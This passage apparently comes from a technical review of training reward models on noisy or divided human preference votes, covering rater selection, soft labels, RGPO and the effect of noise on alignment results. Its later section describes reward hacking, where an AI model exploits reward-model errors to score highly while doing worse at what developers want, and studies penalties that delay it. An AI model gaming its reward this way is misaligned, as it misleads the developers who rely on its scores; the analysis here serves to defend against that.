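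Zhao and Jun's experiments support their rule over uncertainty sampling. In a simulation with 60 large gaps and 40 small ones, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It kept selecting the small gaps, which all involved the same direction in the feature space, and learned little about the rest. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their rule gave the most accurate predictions of held-out votes, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. Each pair in that data had one fixed label, so this test couldn't show what happens when a rule keeps collecting votes on a comparison that divides people.

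### Whom to ask

Teacher selection means choosing the rater whose vote is likely to be most useful. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the rater together, by scoring every possible pairing. With known slopes, a vote's information about the gap is a² × σ′(a × d):

| Reward gap | Careless rater, a = 0.5 | Careful rater, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
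| 4 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

One careful vote is worth 16 careless ones when the items are tied and about seven when the gap is 1. If careful raters charge ten times as much, they are worth hiring only for the closest comparisons. At a gap of 4, the careful rater picks the favourite almost every time, so their votes establish the order but give little information about the size of the gap. The careless rater's occasional errors help to measure it.

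The developer needs votes to estimate the slopes before using them. Liu and colleagues point out that many methods also assume a rater is equally good on every subject, although some of their own work lets the slope vary with the type of conversation.

Differences in taste cause a more serious problem. A rater's fitted slope measures agreement with the crowd, so a system that favours high slopes will send more and more work to people who share the majority's taste. Dissenters then cast fewer of the votes that could reveal the mistake. Reserving some comparisons for randomly chosen raters limits this effect. Letting each rater's gap differ from the average gap also limits it, because the model then assigns less value to a twenty-first vote from the same person than to a first vote from someone new.

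### Dropping, weighting and softening votes

The developer can handle votes already collected by dropping some raters, giving some votes less weight, or keeping the split in votes as a soft label. Dropping raters removes their views along with their noise, and in PluriHarms it appeared to change some majority labels.

Weights and soft labels do different things. If a share p of the votes went to A, the soft-label loss is

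loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

When a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on a soft label p, the probability that A is preferred to B, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by d = ln(p/(1 − p)). A label of 0.7 therefore trains the model towards a gap of 0.85. Giving the label "A wins" a weight of 0.5 halves its influence relative to other comparisons, but that label alone would still push the gap towards infinity.

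The source of p also matters. In the 14-to-6 vote, A's share is 0.7, but the one-answer model described earlier puts the odds that A is better at about 65,000 to one. Training on that probability as a soft label would push the gap toward 11. The probability measures confidence about which response is better, so a developer who uses it as a vote share will treat a divided population as nearly unanimous.

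### Reliability-weighted training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* combines dropping and weighting in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO first fits a Dawid–Skene model with three possible answers (A, B or a tie). The model estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the correct answer is A, B or a tie. A rater's reliability is the average of the three rates at which they answer correctly. RGPO then drops every comparison whose most probable answer is a tie.

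It weights the remaining comparisons by agreement. Leaving out votes for a tie, it computes the share of the votes for A, counting each vote in proportion to the rater's reliability. If H is the entropy of that share, then

weight = (1 + tanh(1 − H)) / 2

With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split gets 0.59 and an even split gets 0.50. An even split therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous comparison, so dropping ties is more drastic than weighting them this way.

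The researchers trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the helpfulness votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref supplied 10,461 comparisons with real rater identifiers, and HelpSteer2 supplied 11,824 with six list positions used in place of rater identifiers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The baselines gave all raters equal weight.

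The table gives win rates against older GPT-4 models on two AI-judged benchmarks, first without RGPO and then with it. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
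| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised 22 of the 24 win rates, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. Most gains were between one and three percentage points. The largest came where ordinary training had failed. Training Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut its Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%.

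It is less clear that the gains came from knowing which raters were reliable. They were at least as large on HelpSteer2, where the "raters" were positions in a list, as on MultiPref. RGPO also labelled 29% of comparisons as ties on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, while equal voting labelled 12% as ties on each. The gains may therefore come mostly from discarding doubtful comparisons. The researchers credit cleaner signals for a 19% reduction in training time on MultiPref, but the number of comparisons also fell by 19%.

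Another filter removed votes that raters had themselves marked as unsure. Llama trained with DPO on the remaining MultiPref votes had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 36.1%, against 38.3% with RGPO. However, the filter removed only 4% of the votes. A fairer test would shuffle the rater identifiers and run RGPO again. If the gain remained, it wouldn't depend on who the raters were.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Changing how steeply the weights rise with agreement moved the same win rate between 36.1% and 39.1%, with no clear pattern. That range is about as wide as RGPO's gain over ordinary DPO, and the paper lists a single random seed.

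### Penalties against reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward model while doing poorly at what the developer actually wants. It can arise from ordinary estimation error, because a search for high scores also finds responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose an AI chooses the highest-scoring of 100 responses. Ninety are familiar, with a true quality of 1 and scoring errors of about 0.1. Ten are unlike anything in the training data, with a true quality of 0.5 and scoring errors of about 1. The highest familiar score will typically be about 1.25 and the highest unfamiliar score about 2.0, so the AI picks a worse response. Subtracting twice the error bar from each score lowers these to about 1.05 and 0, and the AI picks a familiar response. If the developer later collects votes on unfamiliar responses, their error bars shrink and so does the penalty.

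A penalty on rater disagreement doesn't shrink in this way. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the information has an average value of 1.2 but a standard deviation across users of 4.4. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −3.2, so the chatbot leaves the information out, even though everyone's preferences are known exactly. Applied widely, such a penalty favours bland answers that nobody minds. That may be what the developer wants when some raters think a response is dangerous, but the developer still has to decide whose objections count, and collecting more data won't settle that.

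Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a penalty that mixes the two. Their method, PURM, gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s, like the mean-and-variance models described earlier. A response's uncertainty is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other responses. For two responses, the overlap is

√(2 s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

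The overlap is 1 for identical distributions, but it also depends on the means. If every response has s = 1 and the others have means of 0, a response with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1, and one with a mean of 4 has an overlap of 0.14. The penalty is then smallest for responses with unusually high or low scores, which is a drawback in a defence against reward hacking.

The researchers trained PURM on pooled votes from four public datasets, without rater identities. To simulate disagreement, they reversed a share of the preferences at random. PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should. But random reversals also pull the estimated means together, which increases the overlap even if s never changes. The test therefore doesn't show that PURM can detect real differences of opinion.

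The results in training were better. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and had an AI judge compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then declined. The best ensemble reached 50.3% after 896 steps, and PURM reached 54.7% after 960. Removing the penalty gave roughly the same result as the ordinary reward model, and making it five times larger kept the model from learning a stable strategy. This is evidence that the penalty delays reward hacking, but it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty was responsible.

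Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, keeps the two kinds separate. The method divides an action's estimated value by

1 + λ(α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement)

In a small grid world with a trap that looked rewarding, an ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times. Discounting for model disagreement alone, measured across five value estimates, reduced this to 4 visits. Discounting for annotator disagreement alone, measured across three simulated annotators, reduced it to 9, and discounting for both reduced it to about 0.

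The design of the simulated annotators explains much of the method's success. Singha programmed one to favor traps slightly and another to score them erratically, so they were bound to disagree about the traps. Real people might instead disagree about a political question or an unusual writing style. Some of the results are also inconsistent: Singha reports a difference of 3.2 between observed and true returns for the new method, but the reported averages of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1.

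Dividing by uncertainty also works poorly for preference rewards because they have no natural zero. Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and a divisor of 2, and another has a reward of 1.5 and a divisor of 1. The second scores higher, with 1.5 against 1. Subtracting 10 from both rewards leaves the preferences unchanged, but the first response now scores higher, with −4 against −8.5.

### Do pooled votes do well enough?

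A developer might reasonably collect more votes instead of separating rater noise from item uncertainty. Sun and colleagues, in their analysis of Bradley–Terry models, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and that random errors don't reverse the order as long as raters do better than chance.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a reward model's preferences as correct, added errors to them, and used DPO to train a language model on the result. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the original model more than half the time. Below 30% noise, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate.

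Above 40%, however, ten more points of noise lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. With random errors at rate n, the number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2n)², so going from 30% to 40% quadruples it, and going from 40% to 45% quadruples it again. Gao and colleagues cite error rates of roughly 20–40% in real preference data, so some developers are near the point where win rate starts to fall steeply, and a rater model would help them most.

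Their simulations also assumed one correct standard and no differences in taste. When people want different things, pooled votes can rank responses in the wrong order, as in the Pell Grant example, and more votes only increase the reward model's confidence in that order.

Ranking responses in the right order is enough to pick the best of several answers, but the usual training objective also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores. In the ideal solution that Liu and colleagues give, training multiplies the original odds between two responses by exp(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With τ at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. In the earlier tax-law example, the pooled model learned a gap of 0.1 instead of 1, which would multiply the odds by only 1.2. The AI would barely improve on tax law, even though the pooled model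 ranked every pair correctly.

Experiments haven't yet settled how much these problems matter in practice. Of the five experimental studies above, only RGPO used real rater identities, and only on MultiPref. The other four simulated some or all of their noise. Four of the five measured trained models or agents, while Zhao and Jun measured only held-out votes and a choice among eight responses. The tests of best-of-N selection and of PEBS used identified people from PRISM, but neither isolated the effect of modelling those people. AI judges scored most of the language models, so the results don't show whether the models served people with minority tastes better or worse.
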